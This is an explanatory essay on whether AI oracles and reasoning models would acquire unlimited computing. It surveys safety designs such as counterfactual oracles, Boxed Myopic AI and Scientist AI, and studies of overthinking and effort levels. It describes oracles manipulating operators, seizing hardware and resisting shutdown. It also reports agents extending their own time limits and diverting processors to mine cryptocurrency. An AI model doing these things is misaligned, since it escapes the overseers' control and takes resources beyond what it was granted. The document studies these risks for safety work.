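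In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an oracle that can act only by giving answers. They assumed, pessimistically, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. A maximiser would then give such an answer, whatever the question was.

Their counterfactual oracle therefore earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose someone asks for a company's share price in three months. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer. Now and then, at random, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits three months and compares it with the real price. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The reward is

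R = I × S(F, o).

I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². If m is the expected value of F, the average score is

−Var(F) − (m − o)²,

where Var(F), the variance, measures how uncertain F is. The answer doesn't affect the variance, so the oracle does best by answering m. Since only erased answers count, m is the expected value in a world where nobody reads the answer. Persuading people to buy more computers would earn this oracle nothing, because it gets no reward when anyone is there to persuade.

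Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because a company then earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without publication, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions weren't published, but its published predictions stayed too low.

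That would not matter for the bridge. Engineers would replace the bridge if they read that it will fail, but they want to know what would happen if they left it in place. However, scoring the answer requires a real flood or a physical test, and nobody gets the oracle's warning during an erasure.

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and people do read its choice. If L is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week, the reward could be

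R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 26 companies, picking the best one earns 1, the sixth best 0.8 and the worst 0. The reward must cover only one answer at a time, because otherwise the oracle could spread a manipulative message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could do the same together if each supplied half of an answer and people scored them only after reading both halves.

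Neither design limits computation. Even a yes-or-no answer can take any amount of work, as in James_Miller's search for a contradiction in the Peano axioms. Armstrong and O'Rourke were trying to prevent manipulation, and their oracle chooses only its answer. If it could also rent computers before answering, a more accurate estimate would raise its expected reward under either formula. That gain is smaller when erasures are rare, but it doesn't disappear.

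Designers could add a penalty for thinking time, but they would have to put it in the right place in the reward formula. In the earlier example, a perfect answer is worth 100, each minute subtracts 1 and the oracle stops after 23 minutes. If only one answer in a hundred is rewarded but the penalty applies to every answer, a perfect answer is worth only 1 on average, and the oracle answers at once without thinking. If the reward is instead I × (S − c·t), where t is the thinking time, the penalty also applies only in erasures, and the oracle thinks for 23 minutes again.

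### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that exchanges messages with a human operator in a sealed room. The operator gives it a reward between 0 and 1 after each message. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining exchanges earn zero. The agent is "myopic", or short-sighted, because it maximises only

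V = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ,

the rewards from the m exchanges in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then those rewards are final. Power over the outside world would therefore not help it, which makes it an exception to the usual argument for instrumental resource acquisition.

Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap in this reasoning. The agent acts on what it has learned, and its experience fits more than one theory of where rewards come from. The reward could be whatever the operator enters, or whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both theories predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if the second were true, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changed the memory.

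Their solution is to make the agent favour world models that need little memory. Each model is a program that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. A model that may use ℓ units of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β = 1/2, needing 20 more units makes a model's starting weight about a million times smaller. A model in which outside events can't affect the current rewards can wait to simulate those events until the episode ends, when memory use isn't counted. But a model in which outside events can affect the current rewards has to simulate them during the episode, so it should need more memory.

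They call a world model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's own actions in that episode caused. Their theorem is that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof combines three claims. With experience, the agent's model becomes arbitrarily accurate about the results of the actions the agent actually takes. With a small enough β, the agent will very probably stop using models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that. It follows that the agent ends up with a benign model.

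The third claim is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues supported with results from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs. The better programs there used more memory in larger environments. These results fit the general idea but are far from showing that every dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. A dangerous model might save memory by describing the room slightly less exactly, and the assumption is that no such saving would be enough. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the longer version of the paper, still relies on this assumption.

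The proof also assumes that the agent considers the true model from the beginning. To guarantee this, its list has to be enormous, such as every possible computer program, so nobody could build the agent as described. The theorem doesn't cover the early episodes either. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more rewards well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. That seems likely, but they have not proved it.

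The theorem gives a reason to expect that the agent will have no interest in outside computers. It doesn't make the agent use less computing, because the reward doesn't count computing time, and the ideal version would need more computing than anyone could provide. The reward also depends on the operator's opinion, so the agent has a reason to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Once the operator was sure about the bridge, running more simulations would add no reward, even if the answer was wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer.

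### What a deadline prevents

A goal that ends soon can still give an oracle a reason to gather resources quickly. Suppose an oracle has a network connection, no cost term and a fixed deadline, and its answers improve along the exponential curve with τ = 10 minutes. It could think on its own machine until the deadline, or spend five minutes seizing hardware ten times as fast and think on that for the remaining time.

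| Deadline | Quality on its own machine | Quality after seizing faster hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 99.3% |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Shortening the deadline from an hour to ten minutes makes seizing other machines much more attractive, because the oracle has less time to do well without them. Seizing them stops being worthwhile only when the deadline is below about five and a half minutes. To choose a safe deadline, designers would have to know how quickly the oracle could take over the machines, and they could easily overestimate the time it needs.

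Boxed Myopic AI avoids this problem because its rewards are final before the agent can influence anything outside the room. Even an episode lasting a week would therefore give it no use for outside computers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any power it sought would be limited to the room. The objection is serious for an oracle that has a short deadline and a network connection, but not for one whose episode ends before it can reach other machines.

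Even with a network connection, a deadline rules out some plans. An oracle that must answer within an hour gains nothing by turning the solar system into computronium, which would take far longer. It also has no reason to keep checking its answer after receiving its reward, unlike Bostrom's agent, which never stops counting paperclips. But a helper program it started before the deadline could keep running, as Tyler warned, and an oracle with no interest in what happens afterwards has no reason to switch it off.

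*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes short planning horizons among the ways to make AI agents less dangerous. Its main proposal is an AI with no goals about the world.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop this system, called Scientist AI. One part of it proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and less if it is long, with each extra bit of length halving its initial weight. The probability of an answer is an average over the theories:

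P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

Suppose the data give 80% weight to a theory on which the bridge has a 99% chance of surviving the flood, and 20% to a theory on which it has a 60% chance. The correct output is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912, or 91.2%. The bridge oracle's score rose with its chance of being right, but Scientist AI's objective is only to output the probability that its data support. A larger computer could help calculate that probability more precisely, but couldn't raise it to 99.99%. New evidence could change the number, but the objective doesn't reward collecting it.

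Bengio and colleagues argue that extra computing would make this system safer as well as more accurate, because its training has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. They also expect the system to avoid theories that take too much computing to apply, since it could only use them to make poor predictions. It would rely on chemistry for large molecules, for example, even though quantum physics is more exact. This saves computing on particular questions but doesn't limit the total. They expect larger networks to keep giving better results as long as developers can afford the training. Developers would therefore still have a reason to buy more computers, even if the AI had none.

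They also describe several ways goals could return. An AI that maximised its accuracy over the long term might try to make the world more predictable. Sometimes any of several predictions would come true if published, which leaves the AI free to choose among them. A question that assumes something impossible has no correct probability, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. And a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

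Their precautions include fixed training data, no memory from one question to the next, and questions about an imaginary world in which the answer has no influence, much like the world the counterfactual oracle describes. They also argue that a theory with a hidden goal would have to be longer, and ten extra bits would make its initial weight 1,024 times smaller. But they accept that this danger needs more research.

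### LawZero's safety theorem

A critic could reply that accuracy is itself a goal, and that resources would help an oracle achieve it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, answer that developers may penalise a prediction in training for differing from the probability that the data support, but never for what happens after somebody uses it. Nor may developers choose between saved versions of the system by comparing the errors each makes after release. Seizing computers after release would therefore give a version no advantage in training.

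They call such training consequence-invariant, and illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for an upward step, that becomes the true probability. It could steer the number towards 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because it would have to treat positive and negative numbers as mirror images. But it could steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The number would then stay in a narrow range and be easier to predict, which resembles the danger Bengio and his co-authors described in 2025. The mirror-image condition doesn't exclude this behaviour, although the training wouldn't reward it.

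Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds answers it predicts will be harmful. The harm could be the system gathering too much money or computing power. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

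The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 people through 100 conversational turns each, and the predictor has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

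They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, R could be very different. For example, if one flaw caused all 10,000 mistakes and one predictor in a thousand had it, R would be at least about one in a thousand. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly, and that tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small. *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

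The theorem covers the predictor but not the programs that developers build around it, which might search databases, run simulations or call other services. Bengio and colleagues would allow such tools if they make the current answer more accurate and don't train the predictor to influence the world. A learned component could even choose the tools, as long as its only measure of success was reducing the predictor's error. Renting more and more computers could keep reducing that error, so without a penalty or cap on resource use, the component would have the same incentive to keep acquiring hardware as an oracle scored only on being right. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of tool-using systems to later work.

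## How current AI models decide how long to think

Developers of language models already face a small version of the problem that Bengio and colleagues left for later. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in writing before it answers, and more writing often improves the answer. Developers measure this writing in reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, and customers pay for each one.

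How long a model thinks depends largely on what its developers rewarded. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how DeepSeek trained R1, an early reasoning model, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. R1 received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a further reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended. The reward did not depend on the length of the reasoning.

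R1's training resembles that of the oracle in the four-step argument, whose designers score it only on being right. R1 does write at great length, even about simple questions. But it can only write text, and whoever runs it can cut it off, so the lack of a penalty for length wasted computing time and did no worse harm.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first careful studies of this waste in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. The reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary language models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer.

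One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the problem thirteen times. Its first solution took 39 tokens and was correct. In the other 862 tokens, it counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and redid it in binary and in Roman numerals. Finally, it considered whether the answer would change in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. This somewhat resembles the oracle James_Miller imagined, which responds to 1+1 by questioning the foundations of arithmetic, although the model did stop.

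Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in three sets of mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution had already reached it. The models used more tokens on harder problems but repeated themselves more on easy ones. In one set, R1 gave an average of 4.6 solutions to the easier problems and 3.9 to the harder ones.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, and on hard puzzles and competition mathematics. Six of its results show the range.

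| Model | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 0 | 97.1% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 0 | 96.9% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 1,632 | 98.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% | 57.9% |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% | 42.9% |

Turning on Qwen3's reasoning nearly tripled its accuracy on the hard questions but added less than two percentage points on the easy ones. The choice of questions exaggerates this contrast. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the hard tasks because reasoning was known to help with them, and kept most of the easy questions only if another model had answered them correctly all eight times, which left little room for improvement. Still, o3 did better than Qwen3 on the hard questions while using about a seventh as many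 tokens on the easy ones, so a model can do well on hard questions without thinking at length about easy ones.

The waste on any one question is small. At $50 per million tokens, the price Willison used to estimate the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, 1,632 tokens cost about eight cents. But a company that answers a billion such questions would spend about $80 million, so it has a reason to train its models to stop sooner.

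### How much of the thinking is wasted

More recent studies look for the point at which a model could have stopped. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut off each piece of reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. They tested six openly available models on mathematics, science and programming. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak. Final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below the peak.

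These figures probably overstate the problem. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true value, so some of the fall from the peak may be due to chance. Guan and colleagues also identified the best stopping point afterwards, using correct answers that the model didn't have.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds the first point at which a model's provisional answer matches its final one, whether or not that answer is right. In five models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning came after this point. That doesn't make all of it wasteful, because partway through a hard problem, another check could still change the answer. This justification is weaker for easy problems, such as when a model solves 2 + 3 for the thirteenth time.

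Stronger models seem to be better at deciding which problems need more thought. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Models that thought longer tended to solve fewer puzzles, with a correlation of −0.75. The stronger models saved more of their thinking for the hard puzzles, while the weaker ones thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones. Raising the effort level helped only some of the four models tested this way.

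This slightly supports Young over the commenter who expected more capable models to behave like maximisers. But ten models is a small sample, and their developers may have trained the stronger ones to save tokens.

Models can also stop too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that early reasoning models often abandoned a promising approach to a difficult problem and started another. They switched more often when they got the answer wrong. A long piece of reasoning may therefore consist of many short attempts, none of them thorough.

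### When longer thinking gives worse answers

The third step in the argument for unlimited acquisition is that more computing power would make an answer at least slightly more likely to be right. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more computation makes answers less likely to be right. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning.

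R1 did much worse, with its accuracy falling from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest when the question contained five distracting statements. This comparison sorted five answers to each question by length, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than resulted from them. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 showed no such fall. Opus 4 got worse with more reasoning under both methods, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning reduced accuracy.

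Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seemed plausible but predicted little. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected the mistake.

The harm from longer reasoning depends on the model and the task. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and o3 improved with more reasoning on a version of the fruit question that used snippets of computer code as distractions. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found the harm on tests with and without images. On these tests, models often reached a correct answer early and then abandoned it, mostly because of errors in logic or vision and seldom because of bad arithmetic.

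Good's principle that free information can't hurt assumes a reasoner that weighs each new thought correctly, which these models don't always do. An oracle with the same weakness could still find a use for more hardware, even where longer thinking would make its answer worse. For example, it could answer the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, a common method that Raschka describes, and a larger data centre could run more of these attempts at once.

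Longer reasoning can change a model's stated attitudes as well as its accuracy. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off in favour of a better assistant, along with similar questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this less often as its reasoning grew longer, falling from 60% of answers to 47%, while o3's acceptance rose from 72% to 76%. These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. But the results suggest that testers should check a model at the same effort levels its users will choose.

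### Putting a price on reasoning tokens

Developers can make stopping worthwhile by adding a cost term to the training reward. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took the idea directly from Russell and Wefald's value of computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives their reward for a piece of reasoning z about a question x with correct answer y:

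R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ·l(z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. In the last term, l(z) is the number of tokens and γ (gamma) is the penalty for each.

Suppose γ, the penalty per token, is 0.001 and some reasoning raises the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 90%. Using natural logarithms, the gain is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. The net reward is positive if the reasoning takes 300 tokens and negative if it takes 1,000. If a model already has a 99.9% chance of adding 2 and 3 correctly, reasoning could gain at most about 0.001, which is the penalty for one token. Models trained this way learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

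Because the reward depends on the logarithm of the chance of success, doubling that chance from 1% to 2% earns as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%. This reward therefore justifies more thinking on nearly hopeless questions than the earlier stopping formula, which values each percentage point equally.

Chen and colleagues reduced waste in a simpler way. They had QwQ-32B-Preview answer many problems, removed the redundant solutions from its responses, and trained it on the shortened responses. The retrained model used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, with no loss of accuracy.

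A user can also set the length directly. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small model by rewarding it for being right and for keeping to a length limit stated in the question. Users could then trade accuracy for computing by changing the limit. The model also learned to reason well in few words, and it beat the much larger GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

The penalty for long answers has to be about right. In *ExpThink* (2026), a correct answer that ran too long earned only part of the full reward. When it earned half, a small model solved 82.2% of the MATH500 problems with an average of 1,417 tokens. When it earned nothing, it was worth no more than a wrong answer, and the model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong. Its score fell to 43.6%, well below where it had started. Raising the share to 0.7 of the full reward improved accuracy on most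 tests by two to seven points but made responses over 50% longer.

Other experiments went wrong in different ways:

- The model in *AdaThinking-E* (2026) could choose whether to reason before answering, and during training it soon stopped reasoning about any question, however hard.
- *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that rewarding length directly could make reasoning longer than intended, or send it round in circles. Length mattered mainly for questions that a model got right only some of the time.
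- *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that a flat price falls on useful steps as heavily as on padding, and proposes penalising mainly the uncertain passages that come after a response has run too long.

The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 found a way to avoid some of these problems. According to Raschka, they alternated between training with a token budget and training without one, and applied the budget only to problems the model could already solve fairly reliably. An earlier Kimi model trained this way used 25% to 30% fewer tokens, with little change in its test scores.

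Developers can also shorten reasoning without retraining the model. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) made a small model less likely to write words that signal second-guessing. Its reasoning became at least 12% shorter on average, and it performed about as well as before.

Developers can therefore train a model to stop, but what it learns depends on what the reward measured. Training a model to use fewer tokens doesn't by itself teach it to use less of any other resource.

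### Who sets the level of effort

By the end of 2026, the large AI companies let their customers choose how hard a model should think. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for its strongest models, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that at every level the model decides whether a request needs reasoning and how much. OpenAI's models offer a similar range of levels and also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

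Developers have to train a model to respond to these effort levels. Raschka reports that the developers of Inkling, an openly available model, stated the desired effort in each training problem and penalized each token more when that effort was low. A user who lowers the effort in effect raises c in the stopping formula, and the model has learned roughly how long to think at that value of c. Kimi K3's developers set a token budget instead. On simple problems with checkable answers, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and any answer that exceeded the budget −1. The model therefore never gained by exceeding the budget, however hard the problem, but tokens within it carried no penalty. OpenAI has not explained how it trains its own models to follow effort levels.

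The highest setting is the closest these products come to an oracle with no penalty for using resources. At this setting, called max, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 works "without regard to token cost", yet it still finishes and answers. Anthropic warns that max is slower and more expensive than the setting below, "often for only a small gain", and recommends it only for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. A model can therefore still stop when its user has removed the pressure to save tokens, presumably because in training it always had to finish and give an answer to earn a reward. This is reassuring about the habits models learn in training, but it is little evidence of how an oracle that really does maximise its chance of being right would behave.

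Models differ in how they treat easy questions. According to the documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 treats the effort level as a ceiling and may not reason at all about a prompt it judges easy. GPT-6 Astra always reasons at least a little. GPT-5.6 is much like the oracle Humbug expected a sensible company to build, which would use almost no resources on 1+1.

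Customers can also set a hard limit on the number of tokens, at which the model stops. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit before it has written any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. Such a model differs from an anytime algorithm, which always has some answer ready. Some developers have trained models to cope with interruption. Nvidia, for example, cut off reasoning at random points, joined it to the original answers, and trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on the result.

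Google has moved away from token budgets. Its Gemini 2.5 models accepted a thinking budget in tokens, and by default varied how long they thought, up to 8,192 tokens. For Gemini 3, Google instead introduced levels that control the maximum depth of thinking, as Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) describe in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, says in AWS's *Adaptive thinking* that letting the model choose how long to think gives better results than a fixed budget, but it gives no figures. Research on metareasoning would predict better results, since the right amount of thinking varies from question to question.

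### Agents and the meaning of "enough"

Reasoning tokens are only part of what an agent uses. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level in its programming assistant also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes before consulting the user. Anthropic's hard limit applies to each request separately, so it doesn't bound a whole task, which can involve many requests if it uses tools. A developer who wants a firm limit on an agent's total use has to add one.

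An agent also has to recognise when it has enough of things other than thinking time. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this in simple simulations of 100 steps each. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. The quantity drifted at random, and the model could add to it but not reduce it. Both models in the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mostly succeeded.

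The models had more trouble with two such quantities at once. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly, then added more and more of the second quantity, often five units more than the time before. Offsetting the random drift required only about one unit per step on average. By step 99 the model was adding 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model earned 325 points for that step's consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess, and both figures were available to it.

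Another simulation asked the models to build up two stocks evenly, with smaller and smaller rewards for adding to either. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one stock, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance helped, but didn't prevent such failures.

These runs may only superficially resemble the runaway maximiser that Bostrom feared, because a maximiser would not have given up over 100,000 points per step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions, or defaulting to a general assumption that more is better. They published examples of the failures without overall failure rates, and in some runs the models did well throughout. Even the February 2026 revision of the study covers only two small models from 2024, and it leaves open how to test reasoning models.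 The experiments do show that a model can keep to a limit for dozens of steps and then ignore it, so a short test of an oracle's restraint could miss the problem.

A few agents have also reportedly gone past limits outside such simulations. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, had tried to extend the time limit its developers had set. Researchers at Alibaba later reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted some of their processors to mining cryptocurrency without being asked.

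The first case fits the argument about oracles well. More time would have helped the system finish its task, it was able to change the time limit, and apparently nothing in its objective penalized doing so. The cryptocurrency mining is harder to explain this way, because it would not obviously have helped ROME with its assigned work. People noticed what had happened in both cases, and neither system gained anything close to unlimited resources. But a penalty on reasoning tokens would not have prevented either incident, because a token count does not include changes to a time limit or diverted processors.
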